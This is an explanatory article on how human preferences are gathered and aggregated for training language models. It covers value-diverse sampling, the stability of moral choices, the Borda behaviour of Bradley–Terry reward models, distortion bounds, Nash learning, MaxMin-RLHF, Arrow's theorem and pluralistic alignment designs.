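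The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and GPT-4o rated each answer on the scales. When the models answered in English, almost all of their scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% had chosen answers that were, on average, more traditional or more concerned with security than those of any model.

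The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer, so it can't show how often people were content with one. The 59% figure therefore doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what chatbots tell them. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some of them gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The finding matters most for preference data because most of that data is in English.

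### Putting different answers on the screen

Developers usually produce candidate responses by giving a model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15% of the sets of four responses contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. If the chance of a traditional answer were the same for every prompt, it would be only about 4% per response. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

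To solve this, they asked one model for all four responses at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then make each answer different from the ones it has already written. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. The models could evidently write such answers but didn't do so by default.

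To test whether the change would help in training, the researchers had GPT-4o simulate an annotator who always prefers one value, such as tradition. They then trained Llama models on its choices among answers to PRISM's opening prompts. When the candidate answers came from repeated sampling, the trained model expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. The same happened with PRISM's own candidates, even though those came from 21 different models. When one model wrote four deliberately different answers, the trained model did better about 70–90% of the time.

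GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so its quirks could have inflated the scores. Zhang and colleagues reply that the comparison is still fair because GPT-4o did this for every dataset. A bigger limitation is that no people took part. The experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference once the answers differ enough to reveal it, but religious users might still find a language model's idea of a religious answer clumsy or insulting.

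The result shows a weakness in a common way of gathering preferences. PRISM used varied groups of people and models, but the models' answers were so alike that a model could not learn some of the most familiar differences in human values from the data. Offering over a hundred models may not help the French website much either, though their answers may vary more in French than in English.

Zhang and colleagues then used the new method to build a dataset called Community Alignment. They hired 3,603 annotators, separate from the 15,000 survey participants but from the same five countries, and paid them $28–90 an hour, compared with £9 for PRISM. For the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately different responses and one ordinary Llama response. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH, an early dataset that Anthropic collected to train models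 to be helpful and harmless.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Annotators' written comments | None | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

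The prompts with ten or more annotators may be the most useful part. If only one person answers each prompt, researchers can't tell whether two annotators disagree or saw different questions. The written explanations also give some idea of why people chose as they did. Coverage is still far from global, with no annotators from Africa or East Asia. Only 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators belong to the groups that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

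### Whether people give the same answer twice

What people say they want from a chatbot can differ from what they choose when they use one. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely. After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related.

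Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Someone who values accuracy most may not think about it when asking for a poem. Whatever the reason, turning people's survey answers into written rules could produce a different chatbot from training on the same people's choices.

People may also answer an identical question differently from one day to the next, which would be more troubling than a mismatch between their general principles and particular choices. Most projects can't detect this because they ask each question once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated questions across ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two patients who needed a kidney and asked which of them should receive the only one available. Six of the 60 questions in each session were the same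 every time, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled so that people would be less likely to notice.

Three of the six pairs were easy, and almost everyone agreed about them. The other three were meant to be hard. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant and had waited seven. The second was also overweight, but could work longer hours after the transplant. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient.

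In the larger of the two studies, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the hard pairs. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated question the same way each time.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests they weren't being careless. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, and used those weights to estimate how far apart the participant considered the two patients. The closer the patients were, the more often the participant switched, as one would expect if people were torn. This pattern also fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument that some options are hard to compare, though the experiment can't show whether a person thinks two claims are almost equal or can't compare them at all.

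The instability carries over into systems that learn from such answers. The researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. On average, predictions matched about 80% of the time for two models of the same person trained on different days, and about 73% of the time for models of two different people. Some of this disagreement comes from the modelling, since even models of an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules matched only 89% of the time. Still, two tools that learned the same doctor's priorities on different days could differ almost as much as tools based on two different doctors.

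Random switching does less harm when many people answer. Suppose 60% of residents usually favour families and 40% usually favour people who have waited a long time, but everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. A large survey would then show about 57% for families, which understates the majority but doesn't reverse it. With a random panel of only 11 residents, the chance that most members choose families would fall from about 75% to about 69%.

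These were small studies of online workers deciding about invented patients. Only 19 people in one study and 52 in the other answered enough questions for the analysis, and people who complete hundreds of questions may not be typical. The exact rates could well differ for doctors, or for residents who know the applicants on a housing list. Still, a council could easily repeat a few questions a week later and let people say that they can't decide. If someone switches, their answer is weak evidence for either option.

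### Language models as stand-ins for people

Consulting people repeatedly is slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked language models to answer in their place. A researcher can describe a person, such as a woman over 50 with a degree, and ask the model to respond as she would. If this worked, a developer could consult any group at almost no cost.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, compared models' ratings with people's. They used existing data in which people of different ages, genders and levels of education had rated online comments for offensiveness and emails for politeness. They tested eight language models and reported mainly on GPT-5.2. They aimed to estimate each age group's average rating.

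When GPT-5.2 had only the task description, its estimates of the groups' average offensiveness ratings were off by a mean of more than 19 percentage points, and it did worst on people over 50. Asking it to adopt a person's demographic profile did not fix this, and the error for the over-50s reached 28 points. Giving it a few examples of human ratings reduced the average error to 14 points. Errors were smaller for politeness, at about 7.5 points, but one version of the method still missed the over-50s' average by 16 points.

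A developer who relied on these simulated ratings would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong. The model gave many consistent answers, which made its estimates look precise even though they were systematically off. For offensiveness, the margins of error that researchers usually report mostly missed the true average. When the model was given only the task description, the margins contained the true average about 12% of the time.

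A modest number of ratings from people largely fixed the problem. Suppose a model gives a set of comments an average offensiveness of 2.4 out of 5. People then rate a random sample of the comments, and the model's ratings turn out to be 0.6 too high on average. Subtracting 0.6 gives a corrected estimate of 1.8 for the whole set. This kind of correction reduced the average error for offensiveness to about 4 points.

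Mehrotra and colleagues also proposed collecting a larger share of the human responses from the groups that the model gets most wrong. This lowered the error for the over-50s slightly, from 5.6 points to 5.2, but raised the average error across all age groups from about 4 points to 6. With either method, most of the improvement came from collecting human responses at all. The choice between the two methods, like the choice of panel in PRISM, depends on whether the researcher cares more about the average or about the group that fares worst.

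The study covers ratings of short texts, and a model might do better or worse at predicting answers to a survey about housing. If it did well, a council could reasonably use it to test questions before asking residents. It would still be a poor substitute for the residents, because predicting their answers accurately wouldn't give them any say in the result.

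## How are conflicting preferences combined, and what is lost?

Developers usually train a single reward model even when annotators disagree, so the training method has to settle the disagreements. Suppose 100 people compare three answers to the same question. From best to worst, 55 of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. C makes the same points as B in slightly clumsier wording. If the developer shows people only A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. If the developer adds C, standard training ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

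### How a reward model learns from choices

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To find the scores, the developer minimises a quantity called the loss:

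loss = −Σ log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), summed over all comparisons

If the model gives one answer a 73% chance of being picked, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the annotator picks that answer and 1.31 when the annotator picks the other. The loss is therefore lowest when the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as one set of scores allows.

Scores can match the preferences between A and B exactly, because a gap of 0.2 predicts a 55–45 split, but no set of scores can match the preferences among all three answers. People prefer A to B and A to C by the same 55–45 margin, so B and C should have equal scores. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's score should be far higher. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit is about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. These scores predict that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

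### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. A beats B and C 55% of the time each, so its Borda score is 0.55. B beats A 45% of the time and C every time, which averages 0.725. C scores 0.225. The Borda scores rank the answers B, A, C, the same order as in the fitted reward model.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices of a mixed population always ranks answers by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematical identity behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

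The proof is short. Suppose every pair of answers appears equally often. If the developer raises one answer's score very slightly, the loss changes in proportion to this sum:

Σ (predicted win rate − actual win rate), over all the answer's opponents

When the loss is at its minimum, the sum must be zero for every answer, because otherwise changing that answer's score would reduce the loss. So each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. For B, the model predicts win rates of 63% against A and 82% against C, which average to B's Borda score of 72.5%.

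The remaining step is to show that answers with higher Borda scores also have higher fitted scores. To give every answer the same opponents, the proof also compares each answer with itself and counts the result as a tie. This changes the three Borda scores to 0.53, 0.65 and 0.32 but doesn't change their order. Against the same opponents, an answer with a higher fitted score has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by Borda score and by fitted score must give the same order.

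The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that every answer can have its own score. A real reward model is a neural network trained on few of the possible comparisons, so it follows the Borda rule only approximately.

Developers can also change the rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues report that many of them first take a majority vote on each pair, then train on the winner as if everyone had agreed. This step, which looks like cleaning up noisy data, ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule). A wins both of its contests, so it would now come first, reversing the result.

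### Compromise answers

A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option head to head. It loses under the Borda rule because 45 people put it last, while nobody puts B last. The rule generally favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this could be one reason some chatbots seem to give "the safe average", in addition to any deliberate safety training.

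Choosing the answer that nobody ranks last suits some questions better than others. There is a good case for it when 100 people have to share one answer about how to word a condolence letter, but if they want a poem, the same rule may give them a forgettable one.

The later stages of training can make the outcome more lopsided than the vote. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the chance of each answer by exp(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often and people prefer A by 55 to 45, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If k is 10, the trained model gives A 88% of the time. If k is 20, it gives A 98% of the time, even though 45% of people prefer B.

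### Near-duplicates

The way B won makes its victory harder to defend as a compromise. C adds no new content and affects the contest only by giving B an opponent that it always beats. If the developer had instead generated a worse copy of A, A would have benefited in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots often repeat themselves when they answer a prompt several times. The number of copies of each answer may therefore depend more on chance than on anyone's preferences.

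In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) studied how to prevent this. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes any of the scores, and they proved that standard reward fitting is not robust. Copies can change the scores even if people can't tell them apart, because each copy adds comparisons with the remaining answers. Extra copies of an answer therefore raise the scores of answers that people tend to prefer to it.

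Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and took the place of human annotators, simulating three types who placed different weight on food, art and romance. On the original data, the reward model scored descriptions about romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest. They built the test to show that the problem can occur, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is.

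Their solution is to weight each answer by how different it is from the others. Each candidate's weight is the share of the space of all possible answers that is closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-copies therefore split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. In the Paris test, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same when the copies were added.

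The guarantee depends on people reacting to near-copies in nearly the same way, and so splitting almost evenly between them. This condition fails in the example with A, B and C, where everyone notices that B is better. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, the weighted scores are 0.525 for A and 0.6 for B, so B still wins. The developer also has to decide which answers count as similar. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" are close in wording but should not count as copies.

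Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose 36 of the 55 people who favour A claim to prefer C to B. B's score falls from 0.725 to 0.545, just below A's 0.55, and A wins. An ordinary annotator who sees one pair at a time would struggle to do this, because it requires knowing which answer is the main rival to their favourite. An organised group rating answers on a public website might be able to.

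### How strongly people care

So far the example has included only the order in which people rank the answers. Suppose their satisfaction with an answer can be measured from 0 to 1. The 55 people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, so they hardly mind which they get. The other 45 value A at 0 and B at 1. The average satisfaction is then:

A: 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.33

B: 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.725

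If the developer follows the majority and chooses A, people are less than half as satisfied on average as they would be with B. (B's Borda score is also 0.725, but only by coincidence.)

The Borda rule picks the better answer here without taking into account how much the 45 care. Suppose instead that the 55 value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the 45 value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. Everyone ranks the answers as before, so the reward model still puts B first, but average satisfaction is now 0.775 for A and 0.325 for B. If people always choose the answer they value more, their choices are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those choices can pick the better answer in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably rank answers by average satisfaction from comparisons alone.

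They give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a slight inconvenience, but some low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

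Giving more weight to strong feelings would help these students, but it would also give more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The developer would also have to measure how strongly people feel on a scale that everyone uses in the same way, which PRISM's slider could not ensure.

### How much satisfaction can be lost

People don't always choose the answer they value more. Their inconsistency provides some information about how much they care, as the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues suggested. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time probably cares less about the difference than someone who chooses it 99% of the time.

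Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, include this in their analysis by giving each person a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(person prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

Here u is the person's satisfaction with an answer, from 0 to 1, and β measures how closely choices follow satisfaction. If β is 0, people choose at random. If β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the one they prefer 99.3% of the time, while a person with a gap of only 0.1 does so 62% of the time. As β grows, choices become so consistent that even a tiny preference looks the same in the data as a strong one.

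In the example where 55 people slightly prefer A and 45 strongly prefer B, the 55 often choose B anyway if β is 5. A then wins only about 35% of comparisons, and the developer would correctly choose B. A keeps its majority only if β is above about 23.

Inconsistency doesn't solve the problem completely. Gölz and colleagues measure what remains by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction that the method delivers, for the population on which it does worst. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up half as satisfied as they might have been. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this floor when there are many possible answers:

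(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 5 the floor is about 2.53, and for larger values it is close to β/2.

An example shows why there is a floor. About 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.04. If β is 5, people in the small group choose the special answer 99.3% of the time, and people in the large group choose it 45% of the time. Overall, the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, so a developer can only guess which answer is special. Yet its average satisfaction is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 for any other answer.

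The information is lost because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. People in the small group care 25 times as much as those in the large group (1 compared with 0.04), but their choices are only about 10 times as far from an even split (49 percentage points compared with 5).

The table compares the main methods at β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that trains a chatbot directly on predicted preferences between answers. The columns differ in whether the trained chatbot must stay close to the original model.

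| Method | No need to stay close | Must stay close |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least 2.5 | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| RLHF | Above 2.5, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Distortion measures the worst case, so a method may do much better with a chatbot's actual users.

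The exponential result for RLHF comes from a contrived but instructive case in which almost all the comparisons involve one popular answer that the original chatbot hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of two rarer answers wrong. Because the trained chatbot must stay close to the original, it can't switch to the popular answer, so it chooses between the other two using the reward model's faulty scores.

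Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. It argues that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give, rather than from RLHF itself. The analysis covers a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. Without a mismatch, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as the floor does, though it may be higher than the floor by a constant factor. The loss grows with the size of any mismatch, and the paper's lay summary calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

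The reply is a good reason not to treat exponential loss as the normal result of RLHF, though neither paper removes the minimum loss. It also suggests that developers should collect comparisons of answers their own model would plausibly give, and be careful about reusing old data from other models. This may conflict with the advice to show annotators deliberately different answers, since following that advice could mean training a model on many religious answers when it rarely writes them by default.

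More information from each person could help. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each is. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. But extra comparisons help only if the method takes into account which ones came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and Nash learning can't do better than the floor, however many comparisons each person gives.

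Existing datasets often contain few comparisons per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) mentions a January 2024 dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a different way to fit the reward model and claims that this method converges on the population's average preferences without sorting people into types. Given the floor, the method can't do this for every population from single comparisons, so its usefulness depends on whether real people's preferences satisfy its assumptions.

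### Nash learning

A single scale of scores can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so any ranking of the three options goes against at least one majority.

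Nash learning from human feedback avoids ranking the answers. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer trains a model to predict, for any two answers to a prompt, what share of people would prefer one to the other. The model doesn't give either answer a score of its own.
2. The chatbot competes against an opponent, usually a version of itself. Each produces an answer, and the predicted share determines how well each has done.
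3. Training adjusts the chatbot to do better against the opponent, and the opponent improves as well. Developers usually penalise both for moving away from the original model.
4. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its answers alone.

At the equilibrium, no other chatbot can produce answers that people prefer to this chatbot's more than half the time on average, apart from the effect of the penalty. When preferences are circular, the chatbot gives A, B and C each a third of the time. If it always gave A, an opponent could beat it by always giving C. When there is a Condorcet winner, the chatbot always gives that answer.

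In the example with 55 and 45 people, Nash learning therefore picks A, whether or not C is among the candidates. Exact copies never affect it, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. But Nash learning follows the majority even when the majority barely cares. If the 55 are almost indifferent but always choose A, average satisfaction under Nash learning is 0.33, when 0.725 was possible. This is compatible with its good distortion bound, because the bound rises with β and perfectly consistent choices correspond to an infinite β.

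The bound also applies only to the average across all users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a method with the best possible guarantee for the whole population can still serve some groups very badly. When the equilibrium is a mixture, two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance, which is fine for a poem but hard to justify for a housing decision.

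### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) counts it among the methods that work with hidden types of preference. It has three main steps:

1. Sort annotators into groups with similar preferences and train a reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, the method starts with provisional reward models, assigns annotators to whichever model best predicts their choices, retrains the models on their new groups, and repeats.
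2. Estimate how satisfied each group would be with the chatbot's current answers, and find the group with the lowest score.
3. Adjust the chatbot to raise that group's score, then check again which group is lowest. The usual penalty keeps the chatbot close to the original model.

In the earlier example, 55 people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and 45 value A at 0 and B at 1. If the chatbot must always give the same answer, this method picks B, because the worse-off group then gets 0.5 instead of 0. If the chatbot can vary its answers, the method would have it give A about 45% of the time and B about 55%, so that both groups average 0.545. Compared with always giving B, this raises the satisfaction of the worse-off 55 by less than 0.05, lowers that of the other 45 by more than 0.45, and reduces the overall average from 0.725 to 0.545.

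The table compares the average satisfaction from each method when the minority cares more, as here, and when the majority does, as in the earlier case where the 55 value A at 1 and B at 0.1. The figures hold if people always choose the answer they value more and the candidates include C.

| Method | Minority cares more | Majority cares more |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.725 (B) | 0.325 (B) |
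| Nash learning | 0.33 (A) | 0.775 (A) |
| Protecting the worst-off group | 0.545 (mixture) | 0.55 (mixture) |
| Best possible average | 0.725 (B) | 0.775 (A) |

The results for the worst-off group are steady because the table assumes that the developer knows each group's satisfaction, which is information the other two methods don't have. A reward model trained on comparisons gives only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score in one group's model leaves its predictions unchanged, but that group will no longer look worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale for the groups, and that choice can determine which group gets protection.

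The method also needs several choices from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same even split as one divided into two camps with strong preferences. The method gives a group of five people the same claim to protection as a group of 5,000. That may be right if the five face a serious harm, but it could let a few people with unusual tastes make the chatbot worse for everyone else.

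### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow first published his impossibility theorem in 1950. It concerns rules that take everyone's rankings of three or more options and produce one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of individual rankings:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
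- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No dictator: there is no one person whose preferences always decide the collective ranking.

A reward model that scores every answer produces a collective ranking, so it can't meet all three conditions. In its idealised form, it violates independence. When 36 people lied about their preference between B and C, A moved from below B to above it, even though nobody changed their answer about A and B. Comparing options by majority vote satisfies independence and unanimity, but the results can form a cycle instead of a ranking. Nash learning produces a mixture of answers rather than a ranking.

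Real reward models may also violate unanimity. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. The same weights determine all the scores, so changing them to fit most comparisons better can put a particular pair in the wrong order. In an extreme case, a reward model that could detect only length would learn to favour long answers if people usually preferred them, and would then favour a long answer even where everyone wanted the short one.

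The theorem requires its conditions to hold for every possible set of rankings, and real preferences may be easier to combine. For example, if people differ only in how long they like answers to be, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority voting never produces a cycle such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The theorem does not show that all ways of combining preferences are equally bad, or that a developer might as well ignore disagreement.

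The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use ratings of how satisfied each person would be, measured on a common scale. Such a method could rank answers by average satisfaction, and the order of A and B would then never depend on C. But satisfaction is hard to measure. Unlike an election, a chatbot doesn't have to produce one winner for everyone, since it can give different people different answers or offer one person several.

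## What should a system do with disagreement that remains?

Suppose a city asks its residents whether to expand its car-free streets. Half want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep cars where they are. A chatbot that always gave the most popular answer would recommend broad expansion to everyone. This example comes from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of attempts to make AI systems reflect differing human values instead of one average.

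*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three other things the chatbot could do. It could set out all three positions (Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of views the public finds acceptable). It could answer from a perspective the user chooses, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first (steerable pluralism). Or it could vary its answer between conversations, recommending broad expansion half the time, exemptions 30% of the time and no change 20% of the time (distributional pluralism).

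### Showing the range of reasonable answers

A developer can build the first kind of system by collecting many different answers to a question and training a model to combine them in one reply. Asking the model the same question repeatedly probably won't produce enough variety, because Zhang and colleagues rarely got a traditional answer that way. To test the system, the developer lists the reasonable and unreasonable answers to each question, then uses a second model to detect which of them a reply contains. A reply scores poorly if it leaves out a reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one.

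Writing the lists is the hard part. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The second condition can admit popular mistakes. If a third of residents wrongly believed that car-free streets slow down ambulances, a chatbot might present the belief as one side of a debate, which journalists call false balance.

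Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that language models struggle with this. A system should also state support and certainty separately. If a third of residents believe a claim but the evidence is against it, a reader who sees only the level of support may be misled.

There is little evidence on how well this design works. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that had a clear pluralistic aim and checked it against the views of a defined group of people. Only four concerned the range of views, and none checked whether a system covered the range within a particular country or subgroup.

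### Adapting to a chosen perspective

A developer can make a system steerable toward a particular perspective by describing it in the prompt, or by training the model on text or ratings from people who hold it. The developer can then use human judges, or a reward model trained for that perspective, to check whether the answers follow faithfully from it.

A system can adapt its answers to a perspective and still misrepresent it. For example, a chatbot that mentions grandchildren whenever the user is over 60 has adapted to a stereotype. When Mehrotra and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to answer as people over 50, its estimates of that group's ratings became worse. Someone must also decide which perspectives to allow, since few developers would want a chatbot to adopt a racist's outlook on request.

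*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 language models on 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a description of a community, a post and about four replies, and had to pick the reply the community liked most. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. When the models had to estimate how support was divided among the replies, the order they gave was only weakly related to the real one, with a best score of 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Models did worse on communities with few subscribers.

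Newer models may do better. Reddit publishes only a reply's net votes, so the researchers had to estimate the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, and votes can reflect humor as well as a community's values. Still, it seems risky to assume that a model can represent the views of a small community because it writes fluently about that community.

### Matching the population

For the third design, a developer can train a model on more text from the population it should match, or on survey answers. The developer can then test the model by comparing how often it gives each answer with how often people in that population do. Sorensen and colleagues report some evidence that standard alignment training makes this match worse. That would be consistent with RLHF, which can turn an answer preferred by 55% of people into one the chatbot gives 98% of the time.

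This design suits researchers who want to try out a survey on a simulated public, but it is less suitable for giving advice. If 10% of people hold a harmful false belief about a medicine, a model that matches the population would repeat it in 10% of conversations, unless the developer first ruled out unreasonable answers. Each user would see only one answer, with no sign that the next user might get the opposite. A chatbot with users in most countries also has no obvious population to match.

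A model can match a population's overall preferences and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% prefer option A, and in the second, 20% do, so the overall split is even. A model that reverses the groups, giving A 20% of the time for the first and 80% for the second, also produces an even split, so a developer who checked only the total would find no error.

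None of the three designs removes the need to choose when a decision affects everyone. The council's software could explain all the views on how to rank applicants, but only one household can have the flat.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, which appeared at the AI conference NeurIPS, replace the single reward model with a small set of them. Each reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. The measure of how far a set falls short is:

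calibration error = average of (weight preferring the first answer − share of people preferring it)²

The previous section described 55 people who ranked three answers A, B, C and 45 who ranked them B, C, A. No single set of scores could match their choices, but two reward models can, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Together they predict that 55% of people choose A over B, 55% choose A over C, and 100% choose B over C, which matches the group's choices exactly. A single reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would have an error of 0.135, because it would predict unanimous choices where the group split 55–45.

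In that example the rankings are known. A developer who has only comparisons, and doesn't know which annotator made which, can build a set as follows:

1. Collect comparisons that several people have judged, and record the share who chose each answer instead of only the majority's choice.
2. Train a first reward model to match those shares as closely as possible.
3. For each comparison, calculate the gap between the recorded share and the share that the set currently gives.
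4. Train another reward model to fill the gaps, add it to the set, and choose all the weights again to make the error as small as possible.
5. Repeat until another reward model no longer helps, then train a separate chatbot on each one.

The developer can then use the chatbots for any of the three designs: show the user every chatbot's answer, pick the chatbot that best fits the user, or pick one at random according to the weights.

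The set of reward models doesn't need to grow with the population. To see why in a simple case, suppose a developer picks k people at random and gives each an equally weighted reward model that copies their preferences exactly. If a share p of the population prefers one answer in a pair, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, a typical miss of at most 10 percentage points, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. In practice, the developer doesn't know anyone's full preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, no efficient method can always find a perfect set, even for a single prompt. The step-by-step method is therefore a practical approximation.

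They tested it on four datasets, building up to eight reward models for each from a small Llama model. Sets of only two to four models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than the best possible reward model that always sides with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six models. The models in a set also ranked answers differently from one another.

The single reward model was fairly easy to beat in this comparison, because the test treated its predictions as all-or-nothing, even though a Bradley–Terry model can predict that, say, 55% of people will prefer an answer. The comparison is still relevant to how a chatbot behaves after training, because it then tends to produce whatever scores highest. One of the four datasets used scores from models instead of human annotators. The researchers checked the variety of answers by having each reward model rank ready-made responses,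 so the experiments don't show whether users would find the resulting chatbots helpful or representative.

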